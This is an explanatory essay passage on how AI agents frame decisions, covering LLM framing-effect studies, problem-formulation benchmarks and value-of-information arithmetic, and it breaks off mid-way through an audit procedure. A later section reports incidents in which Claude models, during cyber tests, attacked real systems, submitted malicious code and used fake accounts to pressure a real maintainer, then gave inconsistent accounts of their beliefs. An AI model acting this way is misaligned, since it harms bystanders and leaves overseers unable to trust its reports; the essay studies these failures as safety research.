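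Experiments could settle much of this if researchers fixed the list of outcomes before looking at the agent's behaviour. They might describe each outcome by the tasks completed, the money and computing power the agent holds, and whether it is still running. They could then estimate utilities from half of the agent's choices and use them to predict the other half. A utility function over whole histories would fit the first half perfectly but could not predict the second, because the second half would involve histories that were not in the first.

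Researchers could offer the agent two routes to the same final state, one of which involves lying. An agent that cared only about final states would take whichever route was easier. Adding a small bonus to one option would reveal preferential gaps, since an indifferent agent would always take the option with the bonus. Running the same tests on models of increasing ability, and at several stages of their training, would show whether agents become more consistent about final states as they improve. It would also show whether the more consistent agents gather more resources than their tasks require or try to avoid being switched off.

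## Whether AI agents choose differently when the same problem is reworded

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, November 2026) reports 11,519 choices that six models made between a safe option and a gamble. The four scenarios put at risk 600 people in an outbreak, $600,000 in a reserve fund, 600 pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option keeps a third for certain, and the gamble keeps all or nothing. Two scenarios put the chance of keeping everything at one in three, so both options keep a third on average. The other two give that chance as a range of 10 to 50 per cent. Every scenario has a gain version (such as "200 people are saved for certain") and a loss version ("400 people will die for certain").

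The first two columns of figures show how often each model chose the safe option when it saw only the scenario. The remaining columns show the gap between the two wordings in percentage points, calculated before rounding. Each percentage comes from about 120 runs.

| Model | Safe, gain wording | Safe, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
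| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Each scenario has seven cards of extra information, with titles such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case", and each card has a line about each option. In some runs the model saw the titles, picked up to two, three or four cards, read them and then chose an option. In every model, the gap was smaller with a two-card limit than with no cards. But Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance that a gap under 10 points was small enough to ignore, and they could be confident the gap was that small in only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with a four-card limit than with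 no cards.

It isn't clear that information made the models less sensitive to wording. Most cards gave reasons against the gamble, such as delays and side effects, so a model that gambled under the loss wording then read reasons to stop. The "Benefits" card describes results as kept and the "Worst case" card describes them as lost, so a model that opened both saw both wordings. The prompt also changed from one turn to two. Separating these explanations would require a set of cards that favours neither option.

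Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students. In decisions made after opening at most one card, the students chose the safe option 69 per cent of the time under gain wording and 49 per cent under loss wording. But they saw each topic in only one wording, and the gain scenarios always came first. They also chose how many cards to open, and opened fewer in the later scenarios, perhaps because they were tired. Decisions made after opening more cards showed no clear gap between the wordings, but this comparison can't show whether reading the cards removed the gap, or whether people are more or less susceptible than models.

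### Votes, investments and advice

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (March 2026), Wang and Zhang gave 82 models from 11 families a choice between options A and B, 20 times in each of two wordings. Anyone who picks A survives, while anyone who picks B survives only if enough other people pick B. The first wording describes what happens to the reader, beginning "If you choose option A, you will survive". The second describes what happens to groups if more than half choose A (those who chose B die) or more than half choose B (everyone survives). Models picked B in 4.3 per cent of trials with the first wording and 68.8 per cent with the second. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went only from 25 to 35 per cent.

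The gap is very large, but the two wordings are not quite equivalent. The second doesn't cover an exact tie, and it leaves the reader to work out that A is always safe, which some models may have missed.

Investment figures are easier to reword without changing their meaning. For the CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), James Tait and Brian Pisaneschi sent nine OpenAI models 900 prompts each, covering ten hypothetical situations. In one example, reported in EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026), the same firm is described as either retaining 77 per cent of its clients a year or losing 23 per cent. Wording most strongly and consistently affected the models' evaluations of client retention and of drawdowns, which are falls in an investment's value from its peak.

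The same kind of rewording changes the advice that models give. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and consumer rights. Each states either the chance that a plan succeeds or the chance that it fails, as when a manager tells the database agent either that nine scripts in ten work or that one in ten fails. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain. Their answers changed with the wording in 32.4 per cent of cases, but switched between yes and no in only 0.6 per cent. The models also rated plans as riskier when given the chance of failure, and this effect was largest when success was unlikely. On a five-point scale, the failure wording raised the risk rating by 0.54 points at a 20 per cent chance of success and by 0.11 points at 80 per cent.

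Some effects are smaller. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) tested medical questions with a positive or negative slant. Models' answers agreed on which way the evidence pointed about 76 per cent of the time at baseline and 72 per cent with slanted questions.

### The same words in a different context

An agent's choice can also change when the wording stays the same but the other items in the prompt change. Companies that use language models to grade or moderate text often put many items in one prompt to save money. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether this affects the verdicts. They had five small open models judge 2,000 social-media comments for harm and 2,000 students' answers for correctness, in random batches of 25. Assigning the same items to new batches changed 11 to 22 per cent of decisions. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording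 the instructions, changed at most 8.4 per cent. In four larger models, new batches changed 6 to 15 per cent.

A model graded one student's answer "correct" when it was alone in the prompt, "partial" in two batches and "correct" in a third, each time with high confidence. A person had marked the answer correct. Both the other students' answers and the model's own earlier verdicts affected its decisions. When Xie and Alanwar replaced only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, 7 to 23 per cent of decisions changed. Replacing only the texts changed 9 to 26 per cent. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a company that checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem. Clearer cases were more stable. When the models gave star ratings to reviews, putting a review in a new batch changed whether it counted as positive in only 3 to 4 per cent of cases.

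The second way to change the context is to vary what the agent knows about its user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models as personal assistants about 325,000 times. Thirty-two invented users, all called Alex, made requests such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". The assistant could look up Alex's circumstances, and it chose which flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes to recommend from a fixed list. Eight models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every category with reliable data. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price gaps, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5.

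When the assistants had only Alex's emails and no financial profile, the average gap for flights persisted but was about a third as large as with the profile. When they could see only the emails' subject lines, no model had a significant gap.

Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether most of these recommendations left users worse off, since a rich traveller may well prefer a better seat. But when users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. It seems to have kept factoring in comfort for rich users even after they had said that only price mattered. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Setting an exact price limit nearly removed the gap in most of the capable models.

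### Whether both wordings state the same facts

In the experiments on gains and losses, the two wordings may convey different facts. A model could take "200 people are saved" to mean that at least 200 are saved. If it assumes that half of the other 400 will also live, the safe option saves 400 people on average and the gamble saves 200. "400 people will die" rules out those extra survivors, so the two options are equal on average. A model that read the sentences this way would choose the safe option more often under gain wording without making any mistake.

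The outbreak scenario in the November study is open to this reading. Its introduction says only that the outbreak will "affect" 600 people, and the gain version doesn't mention what happens to the other 400. Chandramouli and Gernand concede that the two versions may not be exact complements. Once cards were available, most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak topic. Without it, their gaps were three points or less. Alternatively, the models may have recognised Tversky and Kahneman's famous disease problem and repeated the usual answers to it. *Framing Matters* (2026) argues more broadly that research on language models tends to confuse framing with persuasion or with a change in the facts.

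The objection is much weaker against Zhang and colleagues. A plan either succeeds or fails, so a 60 per cent chance of success means a 40 per cent chance of failure, and no group of people is left unmentioned. Two annotators also checked every pair for other differences in meaning. The CFA Institute's 77 and 23 per cent are complements in the same way. A reader could still take "60 per cent" to mean "at least 60 per cent", but has little reason to when a sentence gives an exact probability.

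Questions with a known answer avoid the problem. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) used simple comparisons of numbers, where the correct answer is "more", "less" or "equal" and the numbers are the same however a model interprets the phrasing. It found that the phrasing of the question pushed models towards wrong answers in a consistent direction. *FramingQA* (2026), which covers law, medicine and finance, found that models with moderate average accuracy could have almost no consistency across framings of the same question. It tested only open models that answered directly.

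Zhang and colleagues also tried stating both probabilities in every prompt. In the three models they tested this way, the rate of changed answers fell from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent. Telling the models to work out the missing probability themselves reduced it only to 22.8 per cent. The CFA Institute likewise found that presenting both sides worked best and that defining framing bias in the prompt did little. These results suggest that the models respond to whichever number the prompt states. But a large drop was to be expected when both probabilities were stated, because the two versions of the prompt were then nearly the same.

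### Bias and chance

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a careless experiment could mistake this for a framing effect. Suppose a model picks the safe option with probability p whatever the wording. Two runs will then disagree with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is 50 per cent if p is one-half. Someone who ran each wording once and counted disagreements would think the wording mattered a great deal.

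Zhang and colleagues repeated prompts to measure how often answers change by chance. Two answers differed 7.1 per cent of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3 per cent of the time when the wordings were opposite. The changes also went mostly in one direction, which chance wouldn't produce. Of the 2,153 changes across all seven models, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". In both groups, which together make up 92 per cent of the changes, the loss wording made the advice less favourable.

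The batch effect has a random part and a stable part. Xie and Alanwar made the models always take the most probable next word, so rerunning the same items one prompt at a time changed only 0.5 to 2.1 per cent of decisions. The random part comes from which batch an item lands in, and a vote over several batches can average it out. But even the majority verdict from 15 random batches differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8 to 18 per cent of cases, so putting items together had shifted some verdicts systematically.

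A bias can also be stable for one wording of a problem but change with another. In the November study, Chandramouli and Gernand tried three versions of the original scenarios, keeping the gain or loss wording the same. Without cards, the gap varied between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. No single figure, including those in the table above, measures how sensitive a model is to framing in general.

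### Newer models and longer thinking

GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, changed its answer most often, in 63 per cent of cases. But among the other six, more capable models did not consistently change their answers less often. GPT-5 changed in 33 per cent of cases, slightly more than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini (29 per cent), while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both changed in about 23 per cent. In the wealth study, two of the smallest models showed the very small effects. One of these, GPT-5-nano, found the financial information but hardly used it. All of these models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, so the newest evidence on capability is already somewhat out of date.

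Reasoning could plausibly make models less sensitive to wording, since a model that works through the arithmetic should notice that 60 per cent success means 40 per cent failure. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and concluded that models trained for mathematical reasoning are insensitive to gain–loss framing, unlike conversational ones. But its loss versions changed the outcomes themselves, so they were not rewordings of the same problem. For example, one problem offers an 80 per cent chance of winning 5,000 or a sure gain of 3,500, and its loss version offers an 80 per cent chance of losing 5,000 or a sure loss of 3,500.

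Someone who dislikes risk can sensibly choose the sure amount in both the gain and the loss versions of a problem. Ge and colleagues' measure scores that person as fully sensitive to framing, because it assumes that choices should reverse when gains become losses. A person who takes the sure gain but gambles to avoid the loss, as prospect theory predicts, scores as fully consistent. So Ge and colleagues' result is good evidence that reasoning models come closer to maximising expected money, but little evidence of whether wording affects the models' choices.

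Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested six biases in 12,350 calls to seven models. Three answered directly, and the other four were reasoning models whose allowance for thinking before answering was varied. More thinking didn't reliably reduce the framing bias in any of the four. However, the framing test had only five items, and the amount of thinking was modest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens (pieces of words) regardless of its limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at most. The items come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which asks for a rating of something described by a percentage or by its complement. People usually give the negative description a lower rating, but all seven models tended to give it a higher one.

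That conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that loss wording made all seven of their models rate plans as riskier. The tasks differ, and models may overcorrect when a question looks like a textbook test of bias, but neither experiment tested that explanation. GPT-5 reasons before it answers and still changed a third of its recommendations, so reasoning does not fully prevent framing effects.

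More information has mixed effects. Cards narrowed the gap for most models in the November study, but information about the user created the gap in the wealth study. There, Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap for flights was larger when it read two emails ($175) than when it had the whole inbox ($91), probably because it chose to read the two about money.

### Errors or reasonable responses

Nobody is likely to defend the wrong answers about numbers. The changed grades are nearly as hard to defend, because the models had a reference answer to compare each student's answer with. (A teacher who grades on a curve has a reason to look at the rest of the class, but these models had no such instruction.)

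The changes in advice are more debatable. A user who writes about a 40 per cent chance of failure may be more worried than one who writes about a 60 per cent chance of success, and a model that becomes more cautious could be responding to that worry. This defence works only if a person chose the words. An agent often takes its figures from a database or another program, where a column labelled "failure rate" instead of "success rate" is not evidence that anyone is worried.

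Some of the evidence fits Sher and McKenzie's account, in which wording affects an agent whose preferences are incomplete. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 98 per cent of the changes were to or from "uncertain". In two of the November scenarios, the options were equal on average, so an agent that cared only about the average would lose nothing by basing its choice on the wording.

Bermúdez claims that some framing effects are rational even in an agent that knows both wordings describe the same problem. That claim is harder to test. The vote is the closest case, because one wording emphasizes the reader's own survival, the other emphasizes everyone's, and both matter. But each run showed the model only one wording, so we don't know whether it would stand by both answers after seeing both wordings.

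The wealth study changes the facts about the user, so it is not about framing in the strict sense. Guessing a user's preference from her income is at worst a doubtful inference if she hasn't stated one. But if she has asked for the cheapest flight, recommending a more expensive one is an error by her own standard, whichever side is right about framing.

One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would run a model many times on each of three wordings of the disease problem: one about lives saved, one about deaths, and one that states both ("200 live and 400 die"). In half the runs, they would first ask the model how many people it expects to die under each option. Zheng's *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* similarly separates beliefs from choices in financial advice. In that study, an irrelevant positive image raised risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but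 hardly changed the probabilities the model stated.

The researchers would then raise the number of lives the safe option saves from 200 to 210, 250 and 300, and adjust the number of deaths to match. Finally, they would show the model both wordings together, ask whether they describe the same options, and let it revise its choices.

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| The model expects fewer deaths under the "saved" wording | The two wordings convey different facts |
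| Its expectations match, and the gap vanishes at 210 | It was indifferent, and the wording broke the tie |
| Its expectations match, the gap survives at 250, and it revises when it sees both | It made an error by its own standard |
| It agrees that the options are the same but keeps both choices and gives reasons | Bermúdez's account |

Incomplete preferences are harder to identify, because a model that has them could also stick with its choice when the other option gets a small bonus. Such a model might decline to rank the options if the researchers allowed that answer. The larger bonuses would also show how many lives could be lost because of the wording. A model that still gambles when the safe option saves 250 people saves 50 fewer people on average, and it then matters less whether its preferences are incomplete or mistaken.

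## Whether AI agents can build the right problem from a request

The rewording experiments gave models a finished decision problem, with the options and results already listed. At work, an agent more often gets a short request and a folder of files, and has to state the problem itself. It can fail by solving the right problem badly or by stating the wrong problem, even if it solves that one well. Researchers have begun to tell these failures apart by using problems that, once stated, a computer can solve exactly.

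Most of the problems come from operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like delivery routes and staff rosters. Such a problem has constraints, which determine the possible plans, and an objective for choosing the best one. In decision theory terms, the constraints define the agent's available acts and the objective defines its utilities.

### Thirty-one paid projects

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 31 tasks built from paid consulting projects worth $3.68 million in total, across ten industries. The agent gets the client's original brief and data, with identifying details removed. It can also question a client simulated by a language model, which provides business facts but no advice on modelling. A hidden program then checks whether the agent's plan meets every requirement. A plan that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the plan's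 quality relative to the solution that human experts delivered and the client accepted.

Eleven models attempted each task five times. When their plans met all the requirements, they were about as good as the experts', averaging between 97 and 101 per cent of expert quality. But the models differed widely in how often they produced such a plan, from 45 per cent of runs for Tencent's Hy3 to 88 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.6. Grok had the best overall score, 0.866, where the experts' score is 1. Its shortfall splits into

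0.116 (unusable plans) + 0.018 (lower quality of usable plans) = 0.134

so unusable plans account for about 86 per cent of it.

A bug in the code can also make a plan unusable, so these scores don't show that the models misunderstood the problem. To find out, specialists read the records of the agents' work and classified each error by where it began. Their eight categories were:

- misunderstanding the task
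- misreading the data
- representing the decisions wrongly
- wrong fixed constraints
- wrong rules for how things change over time
- wrong treatment of uncertainty and of what the planner knows at each point
- a wrong objective
- faults in implementation or delivery

Implementation was the largest category for only two of the eleven models.

| Model | Kind of error | Share of the model's errors |
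|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Objective, or uncertainty and information | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | Objective, or uncertainty and information | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Fixed constraints | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Implementation and delivery | 33.3% |
| Hy3 | Implementation and delivery | 33.1% |
| Hy4 preview | Change over time | 28.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Change over time | 25.5% |

These are shares of errors, and one run can contain several errors, so they don't measure what share of the unusable plans each kind of error caused. A wrong objective may still lead to a usable plan, just not the best one. The scores fit this, since Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 had two of the three lowest quality scores for usable plans, though both were only about two points below the experts.

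The agents also settled on a problem early. Depending on the model, between 87 and 98 per cent of questions to the client came before the agent had written any code to solve the task. Between 11 and 37 per cent of these early questions led to a confirmed fix. For Hy4 preview, the figure was about 71 per cent for questions it asked when it had a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks. This comparison makes late questions look better than they are, because an agent usually asks them about a fault it has already found. Still, agents that rarely go back to the client after starting work have little chance to revise their description of the problem, which they need to do under the fourth view.

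### A school with no start time

An agent can also start with the right problem and then spoil it. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, give an example based on a real project to redesign school start times in San Francisco. In their simplified version, each of ten schools must start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which allows 3¹⁰, or 59,049, schedules. A good schedule avoids having too many pupils start at once, because that takes more buses, and keeps changes from the current times small. If x(q, t) is 1 when school q starts at time t and 0 otherwise, the one fixed rule is

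x(q, 7:50) + x(q, 8:40) + x(q, 9:30) = 1 for every school q

An agent running on GPT-4.1 wrote the code, while another language model played the principal of Everett Middle School. The principal wanted Everett to start later and the pupils to be more spread out. The agent offered to test what would happen if some schools had no start time, to show how tight the schedule was. The principal agreed, and the agent changed "= 1" to "≤ 1" for only one school, McCoppin, so a schedule could leave McCoppin without a start time.

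Leaving McCoppin out can make a schedule look better, because its pupils no longer count towards the busiest start time and its change of time drops out of the average. If the ten schools' times move by 20 minutes on average and McCoppin's moves by 65, leaving it out lowers the average to (200 − 65)/9 = 15 minutes. A perfect solver would then favour a schedule in which one school never opens, just as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot sacrifices whatever its objective omits. The agent had added acts that nobody could carry out, and they scored better than the real ones. In the same conversation, it counted the schools from one for McCoppin and from zero for Everett, so it used the wrong school for Everett.

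Drossman and colleagues compared four designs for the agent, each in conversation with 436 simulated parents, principals and officials. Each simulated person had a hidden utility function. The table shows how often each design found a schedule with the highest possible utility for the person, and the average utility as a share of that maximum.

| Design | Found a best schedule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
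| No briefing, agent writes all the code | 31.4% | 0.81 |
| Briefing on the problem, agent writes code for the model | 50.2% | 0.84 |
| The same, with results returned as a readable timetable | 54.8% | 0.88 |
| Briefing, readable timetable, four fixed tools instead of code | 65.1% | 0.93 |

The four tools let the agent fix or forbid a start time for a school, change the weight on an objective, set a limit on an objective, and undo an earlier change. None of them can remove a school from the timetable. When this agent could not start Everett at 9:30 and also keep the average change below 16 minutes, it told the principal and offered alternatives.

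The test favours the tools, though. The simulated people cared about only three things (their own school's start time, the number of pupils starting at once and the average change), and the tools' designers had provided for all three. Someone who cared about the length of bus journeys would have found no tool for it, whereas an agent that writes code could have added one. A restricted interface stops the agent from spoiling a good description of the problem, but someone must first write that description. It is also unclear how much the tools would help newer models, because Drossman and colleagues did not run the two middle designs on GPT-5. Its success rate was 63.3 per cent with the tools and 44.7 per cent for the agent with no briefing.

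Conversation made a larger difference than the tools did. The agent with the tools found a best schedule 65.1 per cent of the time through conversation, but only 16.7 per cent of the time when it had to answer after a single message. The latter figure rose to 26.3 per cent when the simulated people tried to say everything relevant in that message. Drossman and colleagues conclude that people discover what they want by reacting to proposals. The experiment can't support Shafer's similar view that people construct their preferences, because each simulated person's utilities were fixed from the start. It shows only that those utilities were hard to put into one message.

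### What an answer is worth

An agent can't ask about everything, so it needs to know which answers are worth having. The standard measure is the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns the answer before choosing:

value = Σ P(answer) × (expected utility of the best act given that answer) − (expected utility of the best act now)

Suppose the database agent can ask an engineer whether the backup shares storage with the live database. The agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it does, whether or not the script is faulty. Waiting is worth 80 either way.

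| Engineer's answer | Probability | Tonight | Next week | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | 0.2 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−600) = 30 | 80 | Next week |
| Separate storage | 0.8 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 | 80 | Tonight |

Without asking, migrating tonight is worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 90 = 78, so the agent waits and gets 80. If it asks, it expects 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 90 = 88. The answer is worth 8 points, or about $800, so the agent should ask if the engineer's time costs less than that. (Simply adding the risk to the table gained only two points, because the agent then waited even when the storage was separate.)

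A fact can matter a great deal and still not be worth asking about if knowing it wouldn't change the agent's choice. Suppose the new server might carry a surcharge worth 30 points on either date. The company would want to know, but the surcharge would lower the value of both acts equally, so the value of asking is zero.

### Asking for the facts that change a plan

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, used this distinction in Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records. An operator knows facts that are missing from the records, for example that vehicle 1 must return to the depot by 10:00 instead of 11:40. The agent can question the operator before it submits a plan.

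A solver calculates how much each hidden fact matters. Tang and colleagues avoid having to assign probabilities by using minimax regret, an idea Savage published in 1951. The loss of a plan is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, or 1 if nobody could carry it out. The regret of not knowing a fact h is

min over plans of max { loss if h is false, loss if h is true }

For the database agent, waiting loses nothing if the storage is shared and (90 − 80)/90 = 0.11 if it is separate. Migrating tonight loses nothing if the storage is separate and (80 − 30)/80 = 0.63 if it is shared. Waiting has the smaller worst-case loss, so the regret is 0.11.

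In one task, the agent plans a blend of ingredients for sweets. The best possible profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if glucose syrup cost what the records say, but the best blend would be the same, so not knowing the actual price has zero regret. The price of maltose changes the best blend, and not knowing it has a regret of 0.093 once the agent knows everything else. The value of a fact can depend heavily on what else the agent knows. In a task about door-to-door rides, vehicle 1's deadline has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on rides has zero regret for the first agent and 0.141 for the second.

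Tang and colleagues also planted look-alikes, facts that sound just as important but never change the best plan. For instance, vehicle 2 has a deadline too, but the best plan is the same without it. An agent that understood its problem would learn the relevant facts much more often than the look-alikes.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss of first plan, told everything | Loss of first plan, had to ask | Relevant facts learned | Look-alikes learned |
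|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 3% | 0% |

When the models had to ask for the facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58 to 98 per cent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when they had all the facts. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about eleven questions each time and learned 37 per cent of the relevant facts and 39 per cent of the look-alikes.

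The models might do better in an office than these figures suggest, because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. Without that rule, an agent could ask "any other constraints?" and get every fact at once. A real dispatcher asked that question would probably mention the driver who has to leave early. But the rule doesn't explain why the models learned nearly as many look-alikes as relevant facts.

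In the main tests, a language model played the operator. Tang and colleagues first compared this kind of simulation with people. The agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, worked on the same 22 tasks with human operators (19 participants in 79 sessions) and with an ordinary simulated operator.

| | People | Ordinary simulated operator |
|---|---|---|
| First plan unusable | 32.9% | 48.5% |
| Final plan unusable | 7.6% | 6.1% |
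| Replies to a wrong plan that leave out the correcting fact | 43% | 7% |

People often said only that a plan was wrong, while the simulated operator nearly always explained what to fix. Tang and colleagues therefore adjusted the simulated operator until it withheld the fact about as often as people do (48 per cent of the time), and used this version in the main tests. The participants were not experts in the tasks, and had notes and an automatic check of each plan. Even so, the comparison is a reason for caution about studies whose simulated clients have not been checked against people, since clear corrections may make an agent seem better at working out the problem than it is.

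Neither measure of value gives an agent a way to come up with questions. Tang and colleagues could calculate the regret for each missing fact because they had hidden the facts themselves. The database agent could estimate the value of the engineer's answer only because it already suspected that the storage might be shared.

### A test or a real target

The most serious thing an agent can misjudge is the kind of situation it is in. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody came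 to harm.

The maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The agent may have wrongly framed him as part of the exercise, or it may have known he was a real bystander and gone ahead anyway. Its written reasoning contains signs of both. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent thought the code-sharing site GitHub was probably real, but seems to have concluded that the developers on it were part of the test. The test conditions also pushed the agent towards unusual methods. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and had not expected to need explicit instructions against deceiving people.

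A simple model shows why the attack alone can't settle the question. Suppose an agent gains 10 points by finishing its task, believes with probability p that its target is a real bystander, and counts harm to one as a loss of h points. It attacks if p × h is less than 10.

| | p | h | Expected loss | What it does | If it becomes certain that the target is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong frame | 0.01 | 500 | 5 | Goes ahead | Loss of 500, so it stops |
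| Wrong aims | 0.90 | 5 | 4.5 | Goes ahead | Loss of 5, so it goes ahead |

The two agents behave alike until someone convinces them that the target is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the model for UK AISI in simulated versions of the original test. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was strongest in Mythos 5.

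This is evidence against a simple factual mistake, but the targets were simulated, and the model may have suspected this while attacking them, whatever it said when asked. If so, p was low and we can infer little about h from the result. The same doubt applies to the better behaviour of newer Claude models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

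### Three models that reached real systems

In four sets of tests run by an outside partner, Claude models were told they had no internet access, but they did, and they broke into other organisations' systems. In July 2026 Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment published in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. The assessment looks closely at three of the models, which went wrong in different ways.

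Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared its name with the exercise's fictional target and could be reached from the exercise's network. When Anthropic reran parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This response would be expected from an agent that had framed the problem wrongly, but the model was also careless, because it almost never questioned its assumption.

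An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided it was a complete replica. When it later realised its mistake, it stopped attacking at once. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same record, it kept attacking most of the time, so the wrong frame may not fully explain the attacks.

Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic edited the record to make the evidence clearer and ran the model again from that point. The model became more likely to admit that it might do real harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

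That last result suggests a case between the two rows of the table, because certainty wouldn't have stopped a model that gave real harm no weight. An agent with an h of 12, for example, goes ahead until it is more than 83 per cent sure that the target is real, since 0.83 × 12 is about 10. It would continue despite mounting evidence but stop once it was certain, which Anthropic calls recklessness.

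The probability may also depend on the agent's aims. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to take the outputs as signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but it read it differently when a correct reading would have meant giving up the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It makes the frame a product of the aims, so correcting the agent's beliefs would not be enough, because the agent could find a new excuse to continue.

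### Evidence that would tell them apart

A model's statements about its own beliefs are weak evidence here. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when Anthropic questioned it afterwards, and it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Comparing how the agent reads the evidence with how copies with no stake in the task read it is better, because this doesn't rely on the agent's explanation. The comparison can show that an agent's aims have distorted its beliefs, but not how much the agent cares about harm.

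The value of information is another test. Suppose the agent can, without losing points, ask the organisers whether its target is part of the exercise, and that stopping scores zero. The agent with the wrong frame expects 10 − 5 = 5 points if it goes ahead without asking. If it asks, it expects to go ahead 99 per cent of the time and stop otherwise, which is worth 9.9 points, so the answer is worth 4.9 points to it. The agent with the wrong aims would go ahead whatever the organisers said, so the answer is worth nothing to it. An agent therefore has a reason to ask if it cares about bystanders and has any doubt about its target.

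An agent might also fail to ask because it has no doubt, or because it is bad at asking questions, as the models in Ask2Decide were. To allow for this, researchers could give the same agent situations that raise two equally difficult questions it could ask, one whose answer affects only whether it finishes its task and one whose answer affects only whether it harms somebody else. They would plant equally strong hints that each question needs asking, and use separate copies of the agent to check that it can pick up both sets of hints. An agent that regularly asks the first question and skips the second has a problem with its aims. If it skips both, researchers would have more reason to suspect its picture of the situation. An agent that suspects a test might still ask the second question to look good, so researchers would also need to check records of its ordinary work for the same pattern.

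## Whether tests, training or human review can catch a bad problem description

Researchers can learn about models in general from the experiments described so far. But a company about to let an agent work on its database needs to know, before the agent acts, whether that particular agent has described the specific problem badly.

### An audit, step by step

With the database agent as the example, an audit could go like this:

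1. The agent records its acts, states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities, along with anything it considered and left out. It might note that it ignored hosting prices because they are the same on either date.
2. The auditor gives the same request to a fresh copy of the agent, to see how often the choice changes by chance.
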